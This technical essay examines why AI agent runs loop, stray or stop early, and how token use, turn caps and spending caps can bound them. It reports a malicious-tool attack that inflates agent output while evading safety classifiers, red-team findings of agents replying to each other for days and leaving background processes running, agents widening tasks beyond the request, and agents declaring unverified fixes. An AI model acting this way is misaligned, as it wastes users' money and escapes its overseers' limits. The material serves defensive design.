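The 2% is an assumption, and the best-known research on the subject doesn't provide a measured figure to replace it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examines systems in which several agents work together. It classifies failures into 14 types, based on a close reading of 150 traces (records of runs), and was published with a collection of more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven frameworks. The most common type was repeating a step the agents had already completed, at 15.7% of all failures. Not recognising that it was time to stop made up 12.4%, and stopping too early made up 6.2%.

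These are shares of failures, not runs. One run can contain several failures, and a run with a repeated step may still finish quickly. The figures also come from models and frameworks of 2025 and earlier.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, February 2026) applied the same classification to 310 newer traces. The agents in these traces had to find the causes of faults in business computer systems, each using one of three models released in 2025. Failed runs had an average of 2.6 types of failure with Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful model, and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B, the least successful.

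In Kimi-K2's failed runs, stopping too early was 46 percentage points more common than in its successful runs, and not recognising when to stop was 43 points more common. A developer can't fix such a model just by telling it to stop sooner, because some of its runs already stop too early.

### Repeating an action

In the simplest kind of stuck run, the agent has finished the task but keeps making tool calls. The programmer's agent might continue like this:

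1. It edits auth.ts and runs the tests, and all three pass.
2. It runs the tests again, and all three pass.
3. It runs the tests again, and all three pass.

A run usually ends when the model responds without a tool call, so this rule never ends the run if the model keeps repeating a call. *RADAgent* (2026) describes this behaviour in an open model that processes genetic data. When its software detects a repeated call, it sends a "nudge" telling the model to write its summary. It sent 14 nudges in six sessions. The loop stopped in 12 of those cases and continued to the cap on calls in the other two.

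The developers also tested the nudge on two simulated models. One was programmed to repeat itself until it received a nudge, and it stopped at turn 4. The other ignored all nudges and ran to the cap every time. Because a nudge only gives the model more text, it can shorten many runs but cannot guarantee a limit on any of them.

Software can also end a run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a guard that does this when testing agents on difficult problems. If an agent submits three or more answers in a row without doing any other work, a second model compares them, and the guard ends the run if they all mean the same thing. The comparison is necessary because an agent could submit three different answers for good reasons, or the same answer in three wordings.

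Repetition alone is a poor sign that a run is stuck. Sebin and colleagues found repeated steps in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found them in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. A guard that ended every run at the first repeated step would have stopped most of those successful runs.

Sebin and colleagues suggest that an agent may have to check the same measurement several times to see whether a repair has worked. This makes sense for a live system, but it fits Jha and colleagues' experiments less well because their agents worked from saved data, where rechecking a measurement could not show any change.

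### Retrying a tool that keeps failing

Jha and colleagues found that about 12% of tool calls made with GPT-OSS-120B duplicated an earlier one. In the vast majority of repetitions, the agent repeated a failed call without correcting it. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent usefully re-examined old data in light of new evidence and found none.

A run that does not stop might begin with a request for a server's error rate that misspells the server's name. The tool returns "not found", and the model generates the same request again. The second error message adds only a duplicate of the first to the history. Retrying makes sense if the fault is temporary, such as a busy network, but an expired password will fail every time. The agent may not be able to tell from the error message whether the fault is temporary.

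Sometimes the surrounding program causes the repetition. Hou and colleagues examined an assistant published by NVIDIA that calls its model inside a loop with no limit. Whenever the model returns an empty response, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. The history grows with each empty response, so each attempt costs slightly more than the one before. In another project, LiteRAG, the program keeps asking a model for a plan until it receives one in the correct format, discarding the error after each failure.

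Both programs would pass an ordinary test, in which the model returns a usable response on the first or second attempt. Retries made up 25% of the unbounded loops that Hou and colleagues confirmed in published agent code, more than any other kind.

### Two agents replying to each other

Suppose one company's purchasing agent emails another company's sales agent to confirm an order. The sales agent thanks it and offers further help. The purchasing agent thanks it for the offer, and the sales agent replies that it was no trouble. A person would stop answering here, but an agent instructed to answer every email will answer this one too.

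If each incoming message starts a new run, each run is short. The agent reads an email, sends a reply and finishes normally after two or three turns. The loop spans many runs, so a cap of 20 turns per run would never stop it. The developer would have to limit something else, such as the number of replies in one email thread.

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents had email and a shared chat server. The researchers tried four ways of starting endless loops, including having agents relay each other's messages. Two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days.

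They used only about 60,000 tokens in that time. Even if all of them were billed as output at Claude Fable 5.2's price, the conversation would have cost $2.40. A spending alarm would probably not have gone off, but a one-day limit would have ended the exchange with little loss to anyone.

The researchers also found that short tasks left permanent background processes on the agents' machines. An agent asked to watch a folder for changes can start a monitoring program, report that the program is working, and stop. The run ends after two or three turns, but the limits on the run don't apply to the program, which continues until somebody finds it.

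### Widening the task

An agent can also keep finding new work. The request to fix one failing test might lead to this:

1. The agent finds that the test fails because a software library is out of date.
2. It upgrades the library, and 12 other tests fail.
3. It rewrites the code that those tests check.
4. The new code needs a newer version of Node.js, the program that runs it, so the agent starts changing the server's configuration.

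Every step has a reason, and the agent never makes the same call twice, so a guard against repetition would not detect anything. The programmer might want the upgrade, or she might have preferred to skip one test and stop there.

Sebin and colleagues found that about a quarter of Kimi-K2's failed runs strayed from the task. Often a tool returned a minor error, and the agent stopped investigating the original fault to debug scripts it had written during the run. This extra work did not exist when the user set the task.

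A developer can't reliably estimate the length of a run from the agent's plan, because the agent may not follow it. In Jha and colleagues' experiments, agents abandoned their stated plans in more than half of cases, even with Claude Opus 4.5, one of the stronger models tested. Some agents failed to update the plan when they found new evidence, and some lost track of earlier steps as the history grew. Others concluded that they had found the cause and skipped the remaining steps, which made the run shorter than planned.

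### Stopping too early

Suppose the agent edits auth.ts and reports in its next response that the bug is fixed. That response contains no tool call, so the run ends without another test. This run costs less than the four-turn one, and its final message may look the same.

Jha and colleagues found that confirming an incorrect result was the error that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Sebin and colleagues recommend that developers require evidence from a tool before an agent can finish, such as proof that the original alarm has cleared.

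Preventing an agent from stopping too early can make its runs longer. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) compared four methods of controlling when an agent could finish, using 576 short runs. Some runs began without essential evidence, while others began with everything the agent needed. Evidence-carrying termination stopped too early less often than a simpler controller did, but it used an average of 0.9 more turns and 4,653 more tokens per run, which cost about a quarter of a cent.

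In the main analysis, 66 of the method's runs began with evidence missing. The agent recovered the evidence in only 18 of them, and 17 of those ended with a properly supported answer. In the 66 runs that began with complete evidence, the agent never continued unnecessarily. However, the experiment allowed each agent only four decisions and three additional tool calls, so no agent could spend long searching for evidence that did not exist. Without such a limit, a rule that prevents early stopping by requiring proof could keep a run going indefinitely.

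### Taking the decision away from the model

Sebin and colleagues also advise developers to put the stopping decision outside the model. Jha and colleagues did this in a system that diagnoses computer faults. Ordinary code runs the investigation and gives the model one component at a time, such as a server or a database, with evidence about it. The model labels the component as a cause of the fault, a symptom or healthy, or leaves it undecided. The code records the label and selects the next component.

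This process could also loop, because a new label for one component can send the code back to its neighbours. The code therefore examines each component at most five times by default, so an investigation of 40 components needs at most 200 examinations, whatever the model generates. If a component's label keeps changing, the code marks the component as undecided and moves on.

The bounded system did seven times better on average than conventional agents on a score that rewards a diagnosis only if the system reaches it in most of its repeated attempts. But the method relies on having a limited set of components to label, and a developer who asks an agent to improve a codebase has no equivalent list.

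### Tools that prolong a run on purpose

The stuck runs described so far were accidents or tests of an agent's own behaviour, but an attacker can also prolong a run through a tool the agent uses. In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, a malicious tool leads the agent through extra turns before returning the correct result. They tested the attack on six models and two sets of tasks, ToolBench and BFCL, with each response limited to 16,384 tokens. The table shows the average output per task on BFCL.

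| Model | Normal output tokens | Output tokens under attack | Increase | Normal success rate | Long run and correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658× | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436× | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395× | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174× | 88.8% | 83.3% |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95× | 98.0% | 92.4% |
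| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88× | 98.5% | 82.7% |

Across both sets of tasks, the increases ranged from about 65 to 658 times. They varied mostly because the normal runs differed in length. The attacked runs on BFCL averaged between 57,000 and 91,000 tokens, more than three times the limit on one response, but Mistral Large used only 87 in a normal run. At Claude Fable 5.2's price for output, Mistral Large's 658-fold increase would raise the cost of a task from about a third of a cent to $2.29. A company with 100,000 such tasks a day would pay $229,000 a day instead of about $350.

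Most of the answers were still correct, so a customer who checked only the answers would have no reason to suspect an attack. Two models designed to detect unsafe content flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs, and prompting the agent's own model to flag suspicious behaviour worked no better. These checks mainly detect harmful or irrelevant text, and the extra turns looked like normal tool use. Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the cost, but the attack adapted and used most of what they allowed.

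The experiments took place in a simulator with prepared tool results, and each task needed only one tool. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on a working installation of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with three commercial models. Total input rose to between 2.74 and 16.40 times that of an ordinary request, far less than the increases in the simulator.

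However, the ratios from Zhou and colleagues count output tokens, while the main ones from Dong and colleagues count input tokens, including everything the model rereads. An ordinary OpenClaw request used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens, because each call includes the assistant's long instructions and tool descriptions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest version of the attack added more than 205,000 input tokens but only about 1,000 output tokens, raising the cost per request from 1.9 cents to 28.6 cents.

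The models also reacted in ways that the simulator did not capture. DeepSeek V4 Flash soon wrote a script for the repetitive work, which kept its input below three times the normal amount. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more on trial and error. Under the strongest attack, its cost rose from $0.19 to $1.01, the highest in the study, and it did not return the correct result.

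## Whether a run can be predicted before it starts

The attack on OpenClaw raised the cost of one request 15-fold, but cost also varies between runs with no attacker or endless loop. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects, each with the project's code and tests. Eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2, tried every task four times in the same agent framework, for a total of 16,000 runs. All eight are older than today's best models, so the token counts may not apply to current agents.

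### How much runs differ

On average, a run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a coding question answered in one response. Some of this gap exists because fixing a fault in a large project is more work than answering a question about code. Most of it came from input tokens, which grow roughly with the square of the number of turns.

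When a model repeated the same task four times, its most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest, and 30 times as many in the most extreme cases. If the cheapest run costs $1, the user should expect to pay up to about $2 for the same work, and occasionally $30. Four runs is a small sample, and more runs could have widened this gap but not narrowed it.

The four runs started from the same files and instruction, so the differences between them came from the model's choices and their consequences. On average, the task that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest, and the tasks with higher token use also varied more from run to run. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for the tasks that use the most tokens, where a wrong forecast matters most.

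Using more tokens did not reliably improve results. Bai and colleagues ranked each task's four runs by cost and found that success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. Agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often in the expensive runs. That doesn't show that the repetition caused the failures, because an agent already in trouble has more reason to reopen a file.

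Some models also used far more tokens than others on tasks they could not solve. All eight models solved 230 of the tasks, and all eight failed on another 100. GPT-5 used under 500,000 more tokens on the failed tasks than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. A Kimi-K2 user could save a lot of money by skipping tasks the model cannot solve, but would need a good way to judge difficulty beforehand.

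### Estimates by experts and by the agents

Human judgements of difficulty only weakly predict how many tokens a run will use. Experts sorted the SWE-bench tasks by how long a professional developer would need: less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or more than an hour. The correlation between these ratings and token use was 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement between the two orderings. About 7% of the tasks rated at less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at more than an hour, and 11% of the tasks rated at more than an hour used fewer than the average task rated at less than 15 minutes.

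Agents predict their own token use poorly, even when they can look at the code first. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the project and run existing tests, then asked it to estimate how many tokens the repair would take, without attempting it. The best correlation between estimates and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means those estimates accounted for about 15% of the variation (0.39 squared). Most models did worse on input tokens, which made up most of the total.

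All eight models also underestimated their token use. The gap was largest for input tokens, where the estimates stayed low even when actual use reached the millions. A developer could correct for this by multiplying every estimate by a constant, but that would not change the correlation between estimated and actual use, so she still could not tell which tasks would use the most tokens.

The researchers wondered whether the worked example in their prompt had lowered the estimates, so they removed it. Only two models then followed the instructions consistently, and both underestimated by more than before, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.21.

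Making an estimate also uses tokens. GPT-5.2's estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost about a third as much. For two older Claude models, the estimate cost more than twice as much as the task.

### Forecasting the length of one response

Companies that run models benefit from forecasting response lengths, because a server can then reserve less memory for requests with short responses and process them first. Ouyang and colleagues review several forecasting methods. The earliest estimate the length from the prompt alone. These estimates are very uncertain, because the same prompt can produce responses of quite different lengths, including a few extremely long ones. Some later methods only rank requests by expected length, or predict a range of lengths with some chance of a very long response. Others use the model's internal state and can improve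 the estimate as the model generates the response.

An error in predicting a single response has limited consequences, because the output limit still holds. Such a prediction can also use the complete prompt, while a forecast of a whole run must be made before most of the input to later turns exists.

### Forecasting a whole run

Ouyang and colleagues built TokenCast, a forecasting program that learns from records of earlier runs. They collected 11,712 of these records, covering 240 tasks, six models and two agent frameworks. The program uses decision trees, a standard statistical method, and doesn't call a language model. It forecasts the total before a run starts, the remainder after each call, and each call separately.

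To handle rereading, it divides a run into segments and describes each one with three numbers. The first, n, is the number of calls. The second, g, is how much longer the input has become by the end of the segment. If the segment starts with L tokens of input and uses C tokens in total, the third number is b = C − nL, which is everything above the cost of rereading the starting input n times. When segment B follows segment A, the numbers for the two together are:

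- n = n_A + n_B
- g = g_A + g_B
- b = b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A

The last term is there because every call in B rereads what A added. Suppose that each call adds 2,000 tokens to the history, half of them generated by the model:

1. Segment A starts with 10,000 tokens of input and has 10 calls. It uses 200,000 tokens, so b_A = 200,000 − 100,000 = 100,000. It lengthens the input by g_A = 20,000.
2. Segment B starts with 30,000 tokens and has 20 calls. It uses 1,000,000 tokens, so b_B = 1,000,000 − 600,000 = 400,000.
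3. For the two together, b = 100,000 + 400,000 + 20 × 20,000 = 900,000. Adding 30 calls at the original 10,000 tokens gives 1.2 million, the sum of the two segments.

The rule is exact if the three numbers for each segment are right. In this example, predicting the number of calls matters much more than predicting the length of any response. If the forecast for segment B is five calls short, it misses at least 150,000 tokens, because each of those calls would have read at least 30,000. If the forecast is 1,000 tokens short on what segment A adds to the history, it misses only 20,000.

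### How accurate the forecasts were

For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, TokenCast's forecast of the next call's token use was wrong by 64.5 tokens on average. Its forecast for a whole run was wrong by 144,000, more than 2,000 times as much, partly because a run uses far more tokens than a call. The error was 0.33% of the average call's 19,600 tokens and 30.3% of the average run's 475,600, so the relative error was still about 90 times as large for a run.

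Even that comparison makes the forecast of the next call look better than it is, because the forecast total includes input that is already known. By the time TokenCast makes the forecast, the agent's program has assembled the prompt and can count its tokens exactly. Input made up 99% of the tokens in these runs, which is the main reason a call's total is easy to forecast. That leaves roughly 200 tokens of output in an average call, and an error of 64.5 tokens is about a third of that. Because the 99% is rounded, the error could be well above or below a third of the output, but the output was clearly not predictable to within 0.33%.

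As a run proceeded, the average error in forecasting the remaining tokens fell to 80,000. Much of this improvement came from having fewer tokens left to forecast. As a share of the remaining tokens, the error fell only slightly, from 30.3% at the start to 27.9%. The user still gets a better estimate of the run's total, because the tokens already used are known. An error of 80,000 is about 17% of an average run's total.

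The table gives GPT-5.4's results on all four kinds of task, with each error as a percentage of the average amount being forecast.

| Task | Average tokens per run | Error before the run | Error for the next call | Error for the rest of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 475,600 | 30.3% | 0.33% | 27.9% |
| Answering questions by searching Wikipedia (Search-R1) | 53,500 | 63.9% | 0.58% | 55.7% |
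| Answering multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 50,600 | 15.8% | 0.18% | 15.4% |
| Answering questions about long documents (LongBench-v2) | 771,200 | 4.2% | 0.04% | 3.6% |

The longest runs were the easiest to forecast. In the tasks about long documents, the agent has the document from the start, and rereading it probably accounts for most of the tokens. The search tasks used far fewer tokens but had the largest relative forecast errors. In those tasks, whether the agent searches again depends on what the last search returned.

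Sophisticated methods add little to predictions made before a run starts. On SWE-bench, always guessing the median of earlier runs gave an average error of 179,000 tokens, compared with 144,000 for TokenCast and 152,000 for GPT-5.4's own estimates. Across all the models and kinds of task, TokenCast was less accurate than the best competing method in 15 of 24 comparisons made before the run. It was more accurate in all 24 comparisons made after calls had finished, with errors 27.8% lower on average.

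A forecast can also be a range. Ouyang and colleagues repeated 48 of the tasks many times with GPT-5.4 and had TokenCast give ranges meant to contain 90% of the results. For the next call, the ranges averaged 315 tokens wide and contained 89.8% of the results. For a whole run, they averaged 752,500 tokens wide and contained only 82%. Ranges that wide and unreliable would be of little help to a customer who wants a price in advance.

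These results also depend on having records of similar runs. When the researchers trained TokenCast on one agent framework and tested it on the other, its forecasts before the run were slightly worse than guessing the median. On unfamiliar kinds of task, its error in forecasting the rest of a run was 47% higher than that of the agents' own estimates. After it trained on 20 tasks of the new kind, its error was 15% lower than theirs. Such records are easy to collect for a company that handles thousands of similar support requests, but not for someone who gives an agent an unusual job once.

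### Revising a forecast during the run

In one run, GPT-5.4 repaired a fault in xarray, a Python library for scientific data. TokenCast's forecast of the total changed as follows:

1. Before the start, it was 194,638 tokens, with a range of 104,782 to 333,912.
2. At the 14th call, the agent tried to reproduce the fault and failed, because NumPy, another library that the code relied on, no longer included a name that the code used. The forecast rose to 281,746.
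3. At the 15th call, the agent worked around the problem and its checks passed. The forecast fell to 252,381.
4. The run ended after 21 calls with 243,371 tokens.

The forecast came within 4% of the final figure only after the agent had used about 62% of the tokens. By then the repair had passed the checks, and the agent used the remaining 38% to check its changes and prepare the result for submission.

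A forecast that is poor before a run starts can still save tokens once the run is under way. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs under various token budgets and stopped each run as soon as the tokens used plus the forecast remainder exceeded the budget. On average, this used 21.3% fewer tokens than letting every run continue until it finished or reached the budget. The same share of runs finished, meaning that they reached their recorded end, whether or not the repair worked. With a budget of 174,000 tokens, only 30.2% of runs finished under either rule, but average use fell from 154,700 tokens to 101,100. The saving came from stopping runs earlier when they would have hit the limit anyway.

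### The halting problem

More records and better statistics could reduce these errors. There is also an argument from the theory of computation that, for some questions about agents, no method can always give the right answer.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules and reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can run any program that any computer can. A language model alone is much weaker. Its input length is limited, so it can receive only finitely many inputs. If it always gives the same response to the same input, it amounts to an enormous lookup table.

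Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that unlimited external memory removes this restriction. He connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model, to a store of text and ran it in a loop:

1. The program fetches the next prompt from memory and inserts the symbol at the current position on the simulated tape.
2. The model generates a symbol to write, a direction to move and the name of the next prompt.
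3. The program stores these and repeats the cycle, unless the next instruction is "halt".

This is an agent loop in which the only tool is a memory. Schuurmans restricted the surrounding program to simple text matching so it could not do the difficult part of the computation itself. The machine he simulated has 15 states and two symbols, so the model has to respond to at most 30 different situations. If it responds correctly to all of them, the loop can carry out any computation, however long.

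In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) showed that a model doesn't need external memory for universal computation, because its own text can serve as the memory. The context window moves along the text, and the software adds each new output to the end, where the model will read it later. With one fixed prompt, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system. Ordinary services don't generate text in quite this way, and they stop at a maximum length. In a 2025 talk, *Language Models and Computation*, Schuurmans added that even an untrained model can support universal computation. The result therefore depends on unlimited memory and time rather than on the model's capability.

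The halting problem applies to any system that can run any program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a procedure, H, existed. Somebody could then write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, D runs forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

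In *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to an agent's actions. Suppose a checker could determine for any agent whether it will ever do something forbidden, such as deleting the computer's main folder. For any program, someone could instruct an agent to simulate it step by step and delete that folder if and only if the program stops. The checker could then determine whether the program stops, which no procedure can do for every program.

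Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. It does not cover properties of how a program is written. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that it is easy to check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. In the same way, a developer can check whether an agent's list of tools includes one for sending email. But there is no general method for answering questions such as whether an arbitrary agent with that tool will ever email a customer.

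### Why risk can still be estimated

Shi and colleagues' proof about the checker is sound for agents with unlimited memory and time, but it does not imply their conclusion that undecidability "renders risk pre-quantification impossible".

A limit on turns removes the halting problem. Suppose the agent in their proof simulates one step of the program per turn and may take only 1,000 turns. A checker can then find out whether it will delete the folder by running the program for 1,000 steps. Ouyang and colleagues set similar limits on real runs, stopping each one at 500 calls, two hours or 30 million tokens, whichever came first, so all 11,712 were certain to end. The time limit matters as well as the call limit, because a command that an agent starts on its second turn might never finish.

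The theorem does not set agents apart from single responses either. According to Schuurmans and colleagues, the same problem would arise for a model that could generate text forever, even without tools. The output limit removes the problem for a response, and a limit on turns and time removes it for a run.

Checking everything a limited run might do can still be impossible in practice, since even a single response has too many possible versions to list. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a computer could in principle answer questions about a fixed, finite system, but the search may take far too long. He also argues against relying on designs that are finite and certain to halt, because a system that modifies itself may turn into one that nobody has checked. This objection applies to an agent with a turn limit if the agent can change the limit or start another program outside it, but if it can do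 neither, the run will end.

Knowing that a run will end is not very useful by itself, because the person paying for it needs to know how many turns it will take. The correct answer to the halting question is "yes" for a run of four turns and also for a run of four billion.

Undecidability rules out only a method that works for every program, so particular programs can still be analysed. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several models could tell if a program stops for every possible input, using 2,328 C programs from a competition for software that checks other software. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on programs that stop and 0.97 on programs that can run forever, where 1 is perfect, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well. However, when GPT-5 correctly identified a program that can run forever, it gave a valid proof only 41% of the time.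 The models also did worse on longer programs. The hardest cases are probably missing from the test, because a competition needs programs with known answers.

The loop around an agent's model is often a short program. If it counts turns and stops at 50, a developer can prove that it makes at most 50 calls without knowing anything about the model. The fault-diagnosis system that Jha and colleagues built has a maximum number of calls for the same reason. A developer can also automatically check an agent's code for loops without such a limit.

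Individual actions are easier to judge than whole programs. McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will always stay within its refund limit, but each refund request is a short piece of data, and a simple rule can compare the amount with the limit before any money moves. McCann has a commercial interest in this approach because his company, Mashin, develops a programming language that works this way, but the logic is hard to dispute. Shi and colleagues object, however, that a harmless-looking command, such as listing the files in a folder, can be the first step towards deleting them, and a rule that examines one request at a time may miss the connection.

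A developer can estimate an agent's risk without judging every agent or knowing how any single run will turn out. Suppose she gives an agent 1,000 typical tasks on a test computer, with a turn limit, and it deletes something it should have kept in 20 of them. The estimated risk is 2% per task, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. If the agent makes no such deletions in 1,000 runs, the true rate is probably below 0.3%.

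Such an estimate depends on the sample, so it may fail if customers bring different tasks, the company changes the model, or an attacker searches for an input that causes trouble. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any limited testing scheme that accepts correct evidence, some system passes every test and still breaks the rule. This is a good reason not to treat a low estimate as proof of safety, though the estimate can still be useful. Shi and colleagues themselves propose scoring each action by dividing a measure of trust in the agent by a measure of the action's risk. This quantifies risk, but the software calculates the score during the run.

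### Replies that do not exist yet

The programmer with the failing test can guarantee that her agent's run ends by limiting the number of turns and the time for each command. Her remaining problem is more ordinary than undecidability, since she can't know whether the agent's first edit will make the tests pass.

This obstacle is independent of the halting problem. The loop that Schuurmans built receives no input after it starts, so every step follows from the rules and the contents of its memory, yet no general procedure can determine whether it will stop. An agent that makes a single web search has a short and simple run, but even someone with unlimited computing power and a complete understanding of the model could not work out the model's response after the search without knowing what the search engine will return.

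A forecaster could find some of the missing information before a run starts. In another run that Ouyang and colleagues recorded, Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about a long document and save the answer in a file. It generated the answer in its first call, but it could not create the file because an empty file called answer.md already existed. The run took six calls, and 395,353 tokens came after the agent had replaced the file. The empty file had been there from the start, so a forecaster who knew how the agent would try to save its answer could have foreseen the error.

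Inspecting a task first does not always make the run predictable. Bai and colleagues asked agents for estimates, and these were poor even though the agents could inspect the files and run the tests. The only sure way to learn the results of an agent's edits is to make the edits and run the tests, which is most of the work. Outside a test environment, the agent also depends on things that nobody can inspect beforehand. A website may change before the agent reads it, a server may be busy, or a colleague may answer an email with a question instead of the figure the agent needs.

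## Limits on turns, tokens and money in agent frameworks

A programmer can't know how many turns her agent will need, but most agent frameworks let her set a limit on the run. Frameworks differ in what they count toward the limit, and some apply no limit until a developer sets one.

### What the frameworks count

Anthropic's Agent SDK, the kit from the four-turn example, has caps on turns and on spending in dollars, both off by default. Anthropic considers leaving them off fine for well-defined tasks but recommends a budget for agents in regular use. A run that reaches a cap ends without a final answer. Its result identifies the cap and gives the cost, the number of turns and an ID for resuming the session.

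OpenAI's kit also counts turns. Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party reference for version 0.6.0, lists a default limit of 10. If a run exceeds the limit, the kit raises an exception, an error that halts the developer's program unless the program has code to handle it. That code can return a prepared answer, such as OpenAI's example, "I couldn't finish within the turn limit. Please narrow the request."

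LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, represents an agent as a graph. Each node is a piece of code, such as a call to the model, and the connections determine which node runs next. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, LangGraph's limit on a run counts "super-steps", and nodes that run at the same time count as one super-step. The default limit is 25 in the JavaScript version, and LangChain's *recursion_limit* gives the same figure for Python.

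Microsoft's AutoGen runs teams of agents that send each other messages. Microsoft's *Termination* warns that "a run can go on forever" and lists 11 conditions that can stop one, including limits on messages, tokens and time. By default, a team has no such condition and no limit on turns, according to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._round_robin_group_chat*. Hou and colleagues note that CrewAI, another framework for teams, caps iterations with max_iter.

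| Framework | What the limit counts | Default | When the software checks | What the developer's program gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns | 10 (version 0.6.0) | On each pass through the loop | An error, or an answer the developer prepared |
| Claude Agent SDK | Turns, dollars | None | Turns on each pass, dollars after each response | An error result with the cost and a session ID |
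| LangGraph | Super-steps | 25 | After each super-step | An error, and partial results only if the program saved them |
| AutoGen teams | Turns, messages, tokens, seconds and others | None | After each agent responds | The messages so far and the reason for stopping |

The framework can stop a run only when it checks its limits. If an AutoGen team has a 60-second limit and one agent starts a command that never finishes, the agent never responds, so the framework never checks the time. The developer needs to set a separate time limit on the command.

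Strands Agents checks its caps at the start of each pass. According to *strands.types.agent*, any tools the model has already requested therefore finish first, and the agent can continue from the resulting history. A stricter check could stop the run sooner but might leave a tool call without a result.

### Super-steps, turns and tool calls

A limit of 25 super-steps allows far fewer than 25 turns. In the LangChain forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had not reached a limit of 50. Another user worked out the answer from the source code. In a simple agent, one super-step starts the run, and each model call and each round of tool calls takes one more, however many tool calls the round contains. The last response requests no tools, so a run of n turns takes 1 + n + (n − 1) = 2n super-steps. nirgi's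 run took about 34.

By this formula, the default of 25 allows 12 turns. If the developer adds one node before every model call and another after it, such as one to trim the history and one to keep a record, each turn takes four super-steps and the same default allows only six turns. Even 12 turns is short for a coding agent. Claude Opus 5 averaged 52.5 turns per task on GameLogicBench, which is more than five times the default in OpenAI's kit.

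The super-step limit doesn't restrict the number of tool calls in a round. The agent in the forum post made almost four per round, and it could have made 50 in one round without using another super-step. A cap on turns doesn't restrict tool calls either, since one response can request many tools. LangChain has separate limits for model calls and tool calls, and these can end the run normally instead of raising an error. The forum user recommends basing those limits on what the product needs, and setting the super-step limit five to ten times higher than the longest expected run as a backup.

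A developer whose run hits the super-step limit has to work out why. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* explains that the error often means an infinite loop, but that complex graphs can also reach the default limit in normal use. For complex graphs, it suggests raising the limit, and its sample code uses 1,000. That would allow a simple agent 500 turns instead of 12. At the token rates in the earlier example, the agent could read about 250 million input tokens before its context window filled, compared with 252,000 in 12 turns. If the run was stuck in a loop, raising the limit could therefore let it read about a thousand times as many input tokens.

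### When the count starts over

Most of these limits apply to one run and start again with the next. In one of Microsoft's examples, a writing agent and a critic work on a haiku about Paris, with a limit of three messages:

1. The user's request is the first message, the haiku is the second and the critic's feedback is the third. The run stops before the writer can respond to the feedback.
2. The user starts the team again, and the count returns to zero. The writer revises the haiku, and the critic approves it.
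3. One message remains, and the writer uses it to thank the critic.

The same limit stopped the first run too early and the second too late. Microsoft then adds another condition, which ends the run when the critic writes "APPROVE". A developer can combine the two with OR, so that either one ends the run, or with AND, so that the run continues until both are met. With AND, the limit on messages no longer guarantees that the run will end, because the critic may never approve.

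Anthropic's SDK can restart its turn count without the developer starting a new run. Users can send another message while the agent is working. If the agent reaches its turn cap while that message is waiting, the SDK starts a new count for it. With a cap of 20, an agent that uses all 20 turns on the first message can take 20 more on the second. If another program sends the messages, this could continue for as long as it keeps sending them.

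The dollar total does not restart with each message, so it is the better limit for a long conversation. It resets to zero if the user clears the conversation.

### How a spending cap overshoots

A spending cap can't be exact, because nobody knows what a response will cost until the model has generated it. Anthropic's SDK calculates the cost from the token counts that arrive with each response. Suppose a run has a cap of $5:

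1. The run has spent $4.99. This is below the cap, so the main agent makes another call. Three subagents are each partway through a response.
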